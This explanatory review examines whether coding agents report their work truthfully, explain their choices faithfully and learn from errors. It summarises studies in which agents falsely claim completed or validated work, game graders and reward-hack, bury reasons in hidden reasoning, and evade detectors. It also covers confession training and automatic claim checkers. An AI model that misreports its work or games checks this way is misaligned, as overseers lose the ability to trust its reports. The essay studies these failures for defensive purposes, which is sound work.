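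The other three categories were much smaller, and a claim could belong to more than one. Agents misreported an observation in 13.3 per cent of the claims. For example, an agent that added four items to a list of six reported a total of fourteen. In 12.4 per cent they gave a faulty technical explanation, often by presenting a guess about the cause of a bug as established fact. In 8.3 per cent they used real evidence to support a claim about something else, as when an agent said a new fix was running healthily based on a health check of the previous version.

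Correcting a false claim took an average of 4.3 messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. Half the cases took less than six minutes, and these times exclude the time users spent reading and typing. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28 per cent of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90 per cent in other sessions, though the broken software may have annoyed some of them more than the false report did. These figures cover only the false claims that somebody caught, and if the payments team believed a false report about its retry code, the cost would include the refunds.

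*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a far larger sample, 20,574 sessions, but counted only problems that a developer had objected to in the conversation. A language model extracted 16,118 such episodes, and the agent had misreported its own work in 22.58 per cent of them. This figure is a share of complaints, so it cannot be compared directly with the 37.24 per cent, which is a share of reports. Few logs showed how an episode ended. Across all kinds of problem, the agent had corrected itself without prompting in only 2.99 per cent of the episodes whose ending was known.

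Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. False reports did not necessarily become more common, because the overall rate of episodes fell over the same period. The rise in share was also not statistically significant within editor sessions or command-line sessions alone. Misreporting was more common on the command line, and later months contained more command-line sessions, which may explain part of the trend.

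Both studies use SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues took the cases for their four categories from episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled. The developers were early adopters working in public repositories, and nobody knows how well the rates apply to a company's private code.

### When the agent admits failure

Reviewers with little time may do best to check the reports that claim success. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, and compared 61 final reports with the record of each session. The record contradicted nine of the 40 reports in which the agent claimed to have completed the work, and none of the 21 in which it admitted partial completion or failure.

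Qwen3.6 wrote one of the nine false reports after building an agent for web research. It said that the agent was complete and validated, and that every citation resolved. One round earlier, the automatic feedback had scored both of its practice cases at 5 out of 100 and found no matching citations. In another false report, GPT-5.6 Sol said that its final program produced the required output, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

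Zero out of 21 is a result from a small sample, so the true rate could still be as high as about one in seven. But the result is plausible, since training that favours success is unlikely to teach an agent to invent failures. It suggests that the payments team would do better to spend its checking time on reports of success. Admissions of failure also need following up, but with those the engineer already knows where to start.

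### What the developers report

AI companies now measure this behaviour themselves. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5 had a rate of 4.6 per cent for dishonest summaries of code on Anthropic's own test, compared with 65.2 per cent for the older Sonnet 4.6. But on OverclaimBench, Fable 5 made an explicit false claim in 39 per cent of all its runs. The tests differ, so both results can be correct, but a team that saw only Anthropic's result would expect far more reliable reports than it might get on a long review.

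The card also describes how Mythos 5, the restricted model, behaved in Anthropic's daily work. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises this part, which covers 886 real sessions and six recurring failure patterns. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Anthropic describes the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often goes along with instructions to assert things it knows to be false.

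OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra are encouraging but less specific. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover misaligned behaviour in general, with no separate rate for false reports. Astra also scored 0.0 per cent on a test that tempted it to cheat on hard problems. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer, was not encouraged that specific kinds of misbehaviour had fallen from a high rate to roughly zero in a single generation. A company can remove the behaviour it tests for without removing related behaviour.

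Outsiders often lack the details they need to judge such numbers. Two Stanford researchers interviewed for Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) complained that Astra's system card did not even give the number of questions in its internal hallucination test. The independent studies' methods are public, but the models they tested are already out of date. Smyth and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, not Astra, and the sessions Tang and colleagues studied end in April 2026.

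### Rewarding the appearance of success

The most common explanation for false reports is the way developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader reads the final report but does not check the whole transcript, a model that reviewed all 240 proofs would earn the same score as one that falsely reported doing so, which takes far less work. An honest report that the model reviewed only some of the proofs might even score lower than a false report that it reviewed them all.

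Smyth and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. The model may have learned during training that convincing summaries earn good scores. Or the training tasks may have been so short that the model always did what it reported. It would then have had no reason to learn the difference between finishing a task and claiming to finish it, and its reports would have become false only on longer work. They tested neither explanation, and what causes an agent to make a false claim is a separate, harder question.

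Some evidence supports this. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI's earlier model o3 made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI blamed on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. Yang and colleagues cite the system Qwen-AgentWorld, which learned to predict the output of software tools. It began inserting assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge model without making the predictions more accurate.

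OpenAI responded to the o3 problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. Nobody has published what the rate would have been without that training, but the training does not seem to have taught the models to admit when they stopped early on a task that was possible.

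### Checking the report against the record

A team can check agents' claims without waiting for better training. The harness already stores the evidence that Smyth and colleagues used, so a program could compare an agent's claim to have read every file with the list of files it opened. For the payments team, the harness could attach the test output to the pull request, so the reviewer would not have to rely on the agent's word that the tests passed.

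Logs help less with claims about effects, as the database case shows. Yang and colleagues therefore propose that reports state, for each claim, the version of the code it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and what remains unverified. One agent in their sample tested a plug-in for 19 milliseconds with a stand-in for the real service, then assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung. A better report would have given the result with the stand-in and said that the plug-in had not been tried with the real service. Nobody has tested whether reports in this form lead engineers to better decisions.

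Yang and colleagues also built an automatic checker, FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra and their four categories to compare each claim with the record. In a test on 2,356 claims, 90.93 per cent of those it flagged were unfaithful (precision), and it found 86.98 per cent of all the unfaithful claims (recall). Its macro-F1 was 93.06 per cent. This is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, each of which combines precision and recall. GPT-6 Astra scored 80.42 per cent when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, mainly because it missed about 40 per cent of them.

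FaithDetector is accurate enough to direct a reviewer's attention, but not to replace the reviewer. It missed about one in eight unfaithful claims. It also flagged some claims needlessly, such as an agent's statement that an installation command had created a file that the command normally creates. The researchers annotated the correct answers themselves, so the detector may share some of their mistakes.

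Using a detector as a grader in training is riskier. Yang and colleagues warn that a model might learn to evade it. A model could also learn to say very little, since a report with no claims contains no false ones. They suggest testing whether graders score an accurate report higher than an overstated one and an overly cautious one about the same work.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried a different approach, described in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). After the model has answered, a system message asks it for a confession. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated can therefore admit it and keep the reward it got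 by cheating. In the payments case, the model would list "never charge a customer twice" and have to say whether its code met that requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and ran it on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4 per cent of all answers. The share of violations that went unconfessed was higher, because the 4.4 per cent figure also counts answers in which the model did nothing wrong.

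The grader of a confession can also be fooled, so a model might learn to lie in its confession as well as in its original answer. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty will usually be the easier way to earn the reward. If a false confession would fool the grader half of the time, telling the truth still earns more reward on average as long as the grader accepts a true confession more than half of the time. This is likely, because a model that cheated can point to exactly where it did so.

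One experiment supports this. OpenAI asked a model to write alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words, and used a grader that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the grader became worse at detecting violations. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but they still became more accurate during training, until the model confessed to nearly all of its violations. The result comes from a small writing exercise, and OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept.

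A LessWrong contributor objects in *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* that the argument covers only admissions of guilt. If a model says that nothing is wrong, the grader can verify this only by checking the original work, which is as hard as before. The contributor accepts that confessions help while models are bad at predicting which lies will succeed, but expects this benefit to fade.

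Honest mistakes are a more immediate limit on confession training for software teams. OpenAI found that when the model failed to confess, it was usually confused or had not noticed its error. Confession training might therefore work well on an agent that skipped 239 proofs, because the evidence is in its context. It would do much less for the agent that reported its database fix before examining the routine, because that agent had no evidence yet that the fix had failed.

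## Can agents give the real reasons for what they did?

A reviewer who finds a retry limit of five in an agent's code may want to know what the agent did before setting it and why it chose five. The log of tool calls can show what the agent did, even if its work report is false, but the log contains a reason only if the agent wrote one down.

"Why" can also mean two things. The reviewer may want a justification, which is a good reason for the limit, or an explanation, which is whatever led the agent to write five. If the agent justifies the limit by saying that five attempts get past nearly all network faults, an engineer can check this against the company's failure data without knowing whether the agent ever considered it. The explanation may be that the agent copied the number from another file. The difference hardly matters for this one line, but an agent that copied the number may copy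 it again into a service where five is wrong.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Researchers call an explanation plausible if it sounds right to the reader, and faithful if it gives the actual cause of the choice. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) cites studies in which people found language models' explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. A reviewer therefore cannot judge faithfulness by reading the explanation carefully.

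One way to test an agent's explanation is to change the input and see whether its behavior changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this automatically. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script with a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, compared with one of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b". Gemma had usually traced the arithmetic correctly before getting the range wrong. The names caused the error, so an explanation that blamed the arithmetic would have been plausible but false.

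The other common test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose stated policy is to refuse a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". The policy is poor, but if the model's statement is accurate, an auditor can predict which harmless requests the model will refuse and which dangerous ones it will accept.

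The reasoning that many models write before they answer may not be the real explanation for the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a model's final answer could be recovered from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, before it had written any reasoning. Pushing those activations towards a different answer could change the model's answer, and the model sometimes then made up support for the wrong one.

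The tests have weaknesses too. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and that removing a comma can change its answer, so a single before-and-after comparison proves little. Karvonen and colleagues reduce this problem by sampling many responses and counting an edit as effective only if it changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points. Even then, the result explains a tendency and cannot show what happened in a particular run.

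### A failed test and a partial success

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether models' reports about themselves stay the same when only the surrounding wording changes. He gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 the impossible task of submitting data to a system that rejected every submission with a new demand. With each tool call, the model had to rate its own strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Some runs included a tool that supposedly reset the model's "internal processing state" but had no effect on the task.

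After using the reset tool, the models rated their strain 1.17 points lower on average, although none of the study's 200 runs succeeded. A neutral tool for checking the system's status had less effect. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings dropped 1.48 points after the reset tool but did not change after the status check, so they were not simply falling back from a peak. The reset tool's description alone was enough to produce the drop. When Szeider told the models to ignore such wording and rate only their progress, Gemini and Grok still reported relief, while Claude stopped using the tool.

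Szeider gives two possible explanations. The models may have written whatever fitted the story, or the description may have changed their internal state, as a placebo can ease pain, and they reported the change accurately. Either way, the ratings did not track the task. A team should therefore be wary if an agent reports more confidence in the retry code after a "validation complete" message from a tool that validated nothing. But the experiment does not directly test the answer to "why five?", because a strain rating is not a reason for an action.

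Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did test reasons. They asked 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient with a given profile had heart disease, and had each model explain its answer. Other models then had to predict what the first model would say about a similar case that differed in one or two details. They made each prediction twice, with and without the explanation. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases and measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

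gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent removes 9 of the 30 points of error, which counts as a gain of 30 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, depending on which model gave the explanations.

Most of the explanations' value did not depend on self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations gave a gain of 35.9 per cent, and the unrelated models' explanations gave 31.7 per cent. Across the five families, the models' own explanations were consistently better, but by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues take this difference as evidence that models have some access to their own workings that other models lack.

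Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car drive on and kill four men, or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it made the car swerve, which again killed the men and went against the principle it had cited.

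The two studies are compatible because they set different standards. Szeider required a report to stay fixed when nothing relevant had changed, while Mayne and colleagues asked only whether explanations contain some useful information on average. An agent's explanations could be useful on average and still be wrong about this retry limit. Mayne and colleagues' positive result also comes from yes-or-no questions about short profiles, whereas a coding agent may take hundreds of steps to produce a change. They say that extending their measure to free text is still an open problem.

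### Training models to explain themselves

Developers can train a model on correct explanations of its own behaviour, which they get by editing its prompts and recording what it does differently. But training also changes the model, so it may learn to explain an earlier version of itself.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that a model trained on explanations of its earlier behaviour can learn to explain its current behaviour instead. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, multiple-choice questions that contained a hint, and trained it to state whether its answer would change without the hint. The explanations it was trained to give all described its behaviour before training. A penalty kept its answers close to the original ones, but they still drifted somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's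 explanation fitted the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time. The figure was 82 per cent in a similar test on moral judgements and 63 per cent in one on refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new.

This may be because the model learned to explain its answers using the same computation that produces them. When the researchers altered activations inside the model, its answer and its explanation tended to shift together. If this holds more widely, a provider could train a model once to explain itself, and its explanations would still match its behavior after later training.

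So far, each of these models has learned to explain the effect of only one kind of cue, and success with planted cues may not carry over to ordinary questions. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write more faithful reasoning. A second model that read this reasoning became 35 points more accurate at detecting whether a planted cue had swayed the answer, but only 2 points more accurate at predicting the first model's answers to ordinary variations on a question.

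Karvonen and colleagues trained models on thousands of naturally occurring behaviours to answer the narrow question of whether a specific edit would change their behaviour. The models improved, even on kinds of prompt they had not seen in training. Training them to explain themselves freely gave mixed results, and their explanations misled the stronger predictors with confident claims that were often wrong. A different model trained on the same data about the first one predicted the first model's behaviour equally well. This conflicts with the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found, and whether models have special access to their own reasons remains unsettled.

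A software team can often test a suspected cause without asking the agent for its reasons. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, anyone who can run the model can change its input and look at the result. To find out whether the vague ticket caused the double charges, the payments team could run the agent twenty times with the original ticket and twenty times with a warning added, then count the faulty versions in each set. This would tell them more than the agent's opinion of the ticket.

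### When the session is gone

In these experiments, the model explains an answer that is still in its context window. If someone asks a new session about the retry limit weeks later, the original work isn't in its context, so the model has to infer the reason from files and logs, as any outsider would.

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, explain why a team can't always infer an agent's reasons from its tool calls. Suppose two runs of an agent investigate a database outage, and both check the program that accepts connections. One does so because it plans to check every layer in turn, and the other because it noticed a code in the error message. Their tool calls are identical, so the calls alone don't show the difference. The model may state its reason in its messages, omit it, or supply one afterwards. Providers of hosted models often hide the written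 reasoning or show only a summary, so the team's transcript may lack the passage in which the agent made its choice.

Reasons can disappear even within a session, when the harness shortens a long conversation. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a case in which a user complained that text copied from a terminal contained stray line breaks. The agent, running on Qwen3.8-27B, worked out that it could intercept the terminal program's own copy function and clean the text, but it stated this decision only in its reasoning. After the harness shortened the conversation, the agent built a workaround and wrongly told the user that intercepting the copy was impossible.

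The researchers restarted the session many times from just before that moment. With the full conversation, the agent carried out its original plan in all 15 runs. When it instead received a summary written by the model, which is the harness's default method, it did so in 13 of 35 runs. In 26 of those 35 summaries, the model wrote flatly that the interception could not be done, although the agent had concluded the opposite. Some agents then treated this claim as their own finding, and one wrote "I confirmed earlier" that no suitable interface existed. That agent would have given a false reason to a reviewer who asked about its design.

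Woolford and Suzuki also tested their own method, which preserves the agent's visible messages word for word. With this method, the agent kept to its plan in 24 of 35 runs. All of these results concern a single decision in one project. The researchers had an interest in their own method, but they registered their predictions in advance and used scorers who did not know which method each run had used.

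Logs are better at showing where a run went wrong. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to mark which rules of good conduct agents had broken in each recorded run. Agents had lost track of the state of the task 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. Experiments in *Auditable Agents* (2026) partly recovered what agents had done, and who was responsible, even after the usual logs had failed.

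People also sincerely give reasons for their preferences that did not drive them, as in a 1977 study by Nisbett and Wilson cited in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026). An engineer may likewise be inferring her reasons from the code, though she may still remember something that nobody wrote down, such as an argument with the bank about a limit of ten. A new agent session has at most the transcript, but it can quote that exactly, while the engineer probably can't quote her own words exactly.

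### Reasons written down in advance

In 2011 Michael Nygard proposed the architecture decision record to help software teams remember why they made a decision. It is a short document that states the decision, its context and its consequences, and many versions also list the rejected alternatives. According to *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026), these records are especially valuable for work with agents because neither the code nor the tests can show the reasoning that led from a goal to a particular design.

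Records of design decisions usually cover only large choices, such as which database to use. *Lore* (2026) notes that they omit details such as the alternatives considered for a module's retry logic, and that they go out of date as the code changes. It proposes storing reasons in the commit message, the note saved with each code change. Current messages often omit these reasons. In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), which examined 277 changes to reusable instructions for agents, 76.2 per cent of the messages stated the change's objective, but only 15.2 per cent explained why it was necessary. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) describes a tool that automatically records an agent's small assumptions as the agent generates code, since there are too many to write up by hand.

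An agent that writes its plan before the code cannot fit its reasons to the result. The model then generates the code from text that includes the plan, so the plan can influence what the agent does. The team can test this by editing the plan and running the agent again. The agent might still have chosen the plan for reasons it did not state. In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), software architects reported using AI to write decision records but insisted on human judgement for the reasons in them.

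Vispute and Kadam propose that an agent record its intention and conclusions at every step, while separate programs, which the agent cannot alter, log its commands. As with work reports, comparing the two records would catch a misreported command, but not a false reason for a correctly reported command.

The payments team can therefore answer many of its questions without relying on the agent's knowledge of itself:

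| Question about the retry code | What can answer it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent have the rule against charging twice? | A log of the full prompt | Whether the rule affected the code |
| Why five attempts and not three? | A plan from before the code | Whether the stated reason produced the plan |
| Does the code prevent double charges? | A test that cuts the connection just after a payment succeeds | Failures that the test does not cover |
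| Would a warning in the ticket have helped? | Repeated runs with and without the warning | Whether it would have changed the original run |
| Will the agent make the same choice elsewhere? | Repeated runs on similar tasks | Its behaviour on very different tasks |

Engineers can still use the agent's explanation to decide what to test. If the agent says it copied the limit from another file, an engineer can change the number in that file and run the task again. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly recommend treating a model's explanation as an argument to evaluate rather than a record of its reasoning.

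None of these methods can establish why the agent acted as it did in a particular past run. For an ordinary change, the team does not need to know, because engineers can judge the code and the stated reason on their merits. Not knowing becomes a serious problem if they suspect that the agent had another goal, such as passing the tests by any available means. Mayne and colleagues measured explanations where the models had no clear incentive to mislead, and they leave open whether explanations would remain informative if a model had such an incentive.

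## Do agents learn from their errors over time?

Even if a payments team never finds out why its agent wrote code that charged customers twice, it can try to prevent a repeat. Human engineers avoid repeating mistakes partly by remembering them. A coding agent starts each session with an empty conversation, so someone has to store the lesson where the agent will read it in the next session.

### How a human team learns

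Human teams do much of their learning through postmortems, the written reviews that follow serious incidents. According to Google's *Postmortem Culture*, teams decide beforehand which events require one. Common triggers at Google include any data loss and any incident in which the on-call engineer had to step in, so the double charges would probably need one.

In a blameless postmortem, reviewers assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. They would ask why the ticket left out the danger and why no test covered it, rather than call whoever wrote the retry code careless. The practice comes from healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can be fatal. Google supports it, arguing that people who expect to be shamed stop reporting problems.

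Senior engineers then review the draft and check, among other things, that the root cause analysis goes deep enough and that the fixes have the right priority. The finished document joins a collection of past incidents. New engineers sometimes re-enact an old incident, with colleagues playing the parts and the person who led the original response in the room.

The payments team now has its lesson in three places. The corrective action might be a test that cuts the connection just after a payment succeeds, which protects the code no matter who edits it next. Anyone who looks for the document can read it. The engineer who got up that night remembers the lesson and may mention it a year later when a colleague proposes automatic retries for refunds.

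Google argues that a company can fix its systems and processes but not its people. It credits its postmortems with reducing outages but does not compare its results with those of teams that skip them. If Google is right, much of what a team learns does not depend on anyone's memory, and a good test constrains an agent as effectively as a person. The agent still lacks an engineer's memory of past errors, which covers cases that nobody wrote a test for.

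### Four places to keep a lesson

| Where the lesson is | Who writes it | How long it lasts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current context | The agent as it works, or a user who corrects it | Until the session ends or the harness shortens the conversation | The agent repeats an approach that has already failed |
| Instruction and memory files | Engineers or the agent | Until someone edits or deletes it | The agent ignores it, or it goes out of date |
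| The harness | Engineers, or a program that revises the harness | Until the next revision | It blocks correct work on a different kind of task |
| The model's weights | The provider | Until the provider replaces the model | The customer cannot choose the lesson, and training can weaken other abilities |

An agent can learn from an error within its current context, for example by trying a different fix after a test fails, but agents often carry on as before. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined runs of command-line coding agents and identified the point after which each failed run could no longer succeed. In 82 per cent of the failed runs, the agent kept working past that point. Some agents kept trying to fix the wrong problem, some repeated the strategy that had just failed, and others ran checks that could no longer change the outcome.

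Agents can use lessons saved to a file in later sessions, and this works very well when they have no other way to get the information. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test project with two interchangeable login modules, only one of which the team had approved. Nothing in the code showed which. One session recorded the decision, and a fresh session then had to choose a module. Agents without the record called the choice "a genuine tie" and repeated the mistake every time, while agents with it never did. The result was the same for a frontier model and the smaller Claude Haiku, since neither could have worked out the answer by reasoning.

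Agents can repeat a mistake even when their instructions warn against it. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), agents ran machine-learning experiments under an instruction file. The file said that 100 passes through the training data caused overfitting, where the model fits its training examples too closely, and that the agent should not test this setting again. Agents still tried it at least six times, and it failed each time. They usually justified such repeats by saying that the context was different this time. That will occasionally be true, so the agent has to judge whether an old lesson still applies, which makes this failure hard to prevent.

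Even when agents obey their instruction files, the benefit may be small. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), agents followed these files well and tested their work more thoroughly, but did not solve significantly more tasks. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, notes that very few memory systems save failed checks.

*PROJECTMEM* (2026) proposes logging a project's past failures and having software check the log just before the agent acts, because an ordinary note helps only if the agent reads it. No one has yet measured how many repeated failures this would prevent.

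### When the rules pile up

Adding a rule to an agent's instruction file after an error takes a minute, but there is no obvious time to remove it. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) calls the resulting build-up "catastrophic remembering". In the 1,867 repositories it covered, instruction files grew by an average of 226 per cent, and the longer an instruction had been in place, the less likely anyone was to remove it.

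Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, followed this process in his own repository of notes and small scripts, which three agent tools edited daily. Over six weeks he recorded 118 agent failures, their fixes, and any recurrences. His rule text grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in eighteen days. He cut about a third of it by hand, but it then started growing again.

After a fix, 39 of the 118 failures recurred in some form. Only eight are known not to have recurred for at least a week, and for the other 71 there was too little time or evidence to tell. The largest group, 48 failures, were cases of documentation that no longer matched the files. Each new check removed one kind of outdated statement, but a different kind appeared within days.

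Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested which fixes still mattered by restoring the repository to its state just before a fix and giving an agent the original task, with and without the fix. He did this for five failures, with three runs per condition on Claude Sonnet 5.5. One task was to add a new set of instructions, which also required updating the documentation's count of those sets. Without the fix, the agent left an outdated count in all three runs. With the fix, an automatic check rejected the change and listed the wrong lines, and the agent corrected them in both runs it completed.

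Three other failures never occurred, even without their fixes. For example, an agent had once quoted a decision that a later entry reversed, so a written rule now told agents to read the newest entry first. Sonnet 5.5 did this without the rule. The fifth task tested a written rule against exaggerating how long a job would take. Sonnet 5.5 declined to do the work, so Hassanzadeh Aliabadi learned about this rule only from other models. The older Sonnet 4.5 exaggerated in two of three runs with the rule and two of three without it.

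These samples are tiny, and the system's designer also judged it. Still, the contrast between checks and written rules fits a larger result he cites, in which converting instructions into automatic checks raised compliance from 67.0 to 88.3 per cent. This gives the payments team a reason to turn "never charge a customer twice" into a test instead of adding another line to a file.

However, checks also cause problems. One of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's checks blocked a harmless edit because the text quoted a forbidden command. The same check missed a command that discards unsaved work if an extra option came before it. Engineers can usually correct such faults when they notice them, but this is harder when a program writes the checks.

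### Harnesses that revise themselves

In harness evolution, a model reads records of earlier runs, diagnoses the failures, and edits the harness. It can change the standing instructions, the tools, or the code that controls the agent's work, but the underlying model's weights stay the same.

*Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (Zhao, Zhang and Li, 2026) tested two such methods, AHE and Meta-Harness, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The tasks came from existing benchmarks and were of three kinds: repairing a bug (SWE-Bench), writing a test that exposes a bug (SWT-Bench), and adding a feature (FeatureBench). A harness evolved on one kind of task, then on another, and was then retested on the first.

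In the first stage, Meta-Harness raised the starting harness's score on 50 bug-repair tasks from 82.0 to 94.0 per cent. After five more rounds of evolution on feature tasks, the score on the same bug repairs fell to 32.0 per cent, far below where it had started. The losses were even larger when evolution moved from bug repair to test writing. AHE's harness lost its entire bug-repair score, and Meta-Harness's lost 98 per cent of it.

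To find the cause, Zhao and colleagues examined tasks that an agent had solved before the later evolution but failed afterwards. They traced 87.1 per cent of these failures to verification conflicts, in which a check that suits one kind of task rejects correct answers to another. For example, an agent writing a test should not change the rest of the program, so the harness acquired a rule that rejected any submission that changed other files. The same rule rejects correct bug fixes, because they have to change those files.

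When Zhao and colleagues added this single check to their best bug-repair harness, its score fell from 96.0 per cent to zero. The unchanged model might have repaired the bugs exactly as before, but the harness no longer accepted the repairs.

Another 8.2 per cent of the failures came from workflow conflicts, in which the harness imposed the wrong procedure. Adding the workflow that one harness had learned on feature tasks cut the bug-repair score to 66.0 per cent, partly because this workflow blocked commands that fetch material from the network. Conflicts over time budgets accounted for only 0.6 per cent and made the agent slower but no less accurate.

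An engineer who had spent a month writing tests would still know that a bug fix has to change the program. The evolved harness contained the rule but not the condition for applying it. In one trial it did acquire a condition, but an unreliable one. The test-writing tasks all followed the same sentence pattern, and the harness chose its check by looking for that pattern. It stopped doing this when Zhao and colleagues reworded the tasks.

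The study used only one model and 30 to 50 tasks of each kind, and it tested each harness on the same tasks the harness had learned from. The 94.0 per cent score may therefore overstate how well the method works. Such an overstatement would not explain why performance on bug repair later fell so far below its starting point.

A team could have caught the damage by rerunning old tasks before accepting each revision, much as engineers rerun old tests after changing code. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends this check, along with human approval. The old tasks need to be varied, though. *Bad Genius* (2026) warns that a harness can learn a shortcut that works throughout a benchmark, so new tasks from the same benchmark will not expose it.

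The gains are also disputed. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compared harness evolution with simpler methods that used a similar budget to search for a solution to each task. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, evolution did no better than these methods and carried over poorly to new tasks. But it beat the simpler search by 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system picks up skills in an unfamiliar environment, so it may be most useful where the agent has a lot to discover.

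### New weights

Training could put a lesson into the model itself, so the agent wouldn't depend on a note it could overlook. But the provider decides what to train on. It may never hear about the payments team's double charge, and if it does, only a later model would include the lesson. Training on new material can also weaken older abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Zhao and colleagues borrowed the term to describe a similar problem in harnesses.

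Successive models make fewer errors of some kinds. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from eight providers on maintaining real codebases over up to 20 rounds of changes. Within each provider, newer models always scored higher, and the improvement was larger among models released in 2026. Even so, most models broke something that had previously worked in more than three-quarters of the 100 tasks. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half.

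This progress helps the payments team, but it isn't learning in the way a junior engineer learns from a mistake, because the team's own incident played no identifiable part in it. A new model can also make an old rule unnecessary without anyone noticing, as with the rule about superseded decisions.

### How much agents gain from experience

Continual learning means getting better at later tasks because of experience with earlier ones. It is hard to measure, since a rising score might only mean that the later tasks were easier, and a high score might come from a strong model that has learned nothing along the way. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running every system twice on the same problems. The stateful version keeps what it has gathered from earlier problems, and the stateless version starts afresh each time. The comparison gives a gain:

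gain = (stateful − stateless) ÷ (maximum − stateless)

For example, if an agent averages 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum score is 1.0, memory has added 0.15 of a possible 0.60, a gain of 0.25. The gain is negative if the agent does worse with memory.

The benchmark covers six domains, including sales forecasting and poker. The problems in each domain share a hidden structure that an agent can discover only through experience. In the database domain, for instance, the column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. Halfway through, a migration changes the database, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false. At least two experts in each domain checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience should help.

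The software task consists of 19 real bug reports from two open-source Python projects, nine from tablib followed by ten from tenacity. The agent gets a fresh copy of the code for each report and submits a fix, which hidden tests then check. A failed fix scores zero, and a successful one scores more if the agent needed fewer steps:

score = 1 − (steps − 1) ÷ 40

A correct fix in nine steps therefore scores 0.80. An agent that remembers where the main code is and how to run the tests should need fewer steps on later reports.

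Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and memory. Plain context, the simplest form of memory, keeps the whole history in the context window. Mem0 extracts short facts and retrieves the most relevant ones, ACE maintains a playbook that it updates after each problem, and the notepad systems let the model keep its own notes. Claude Code keeps one long conversation and shortens it when necessary.

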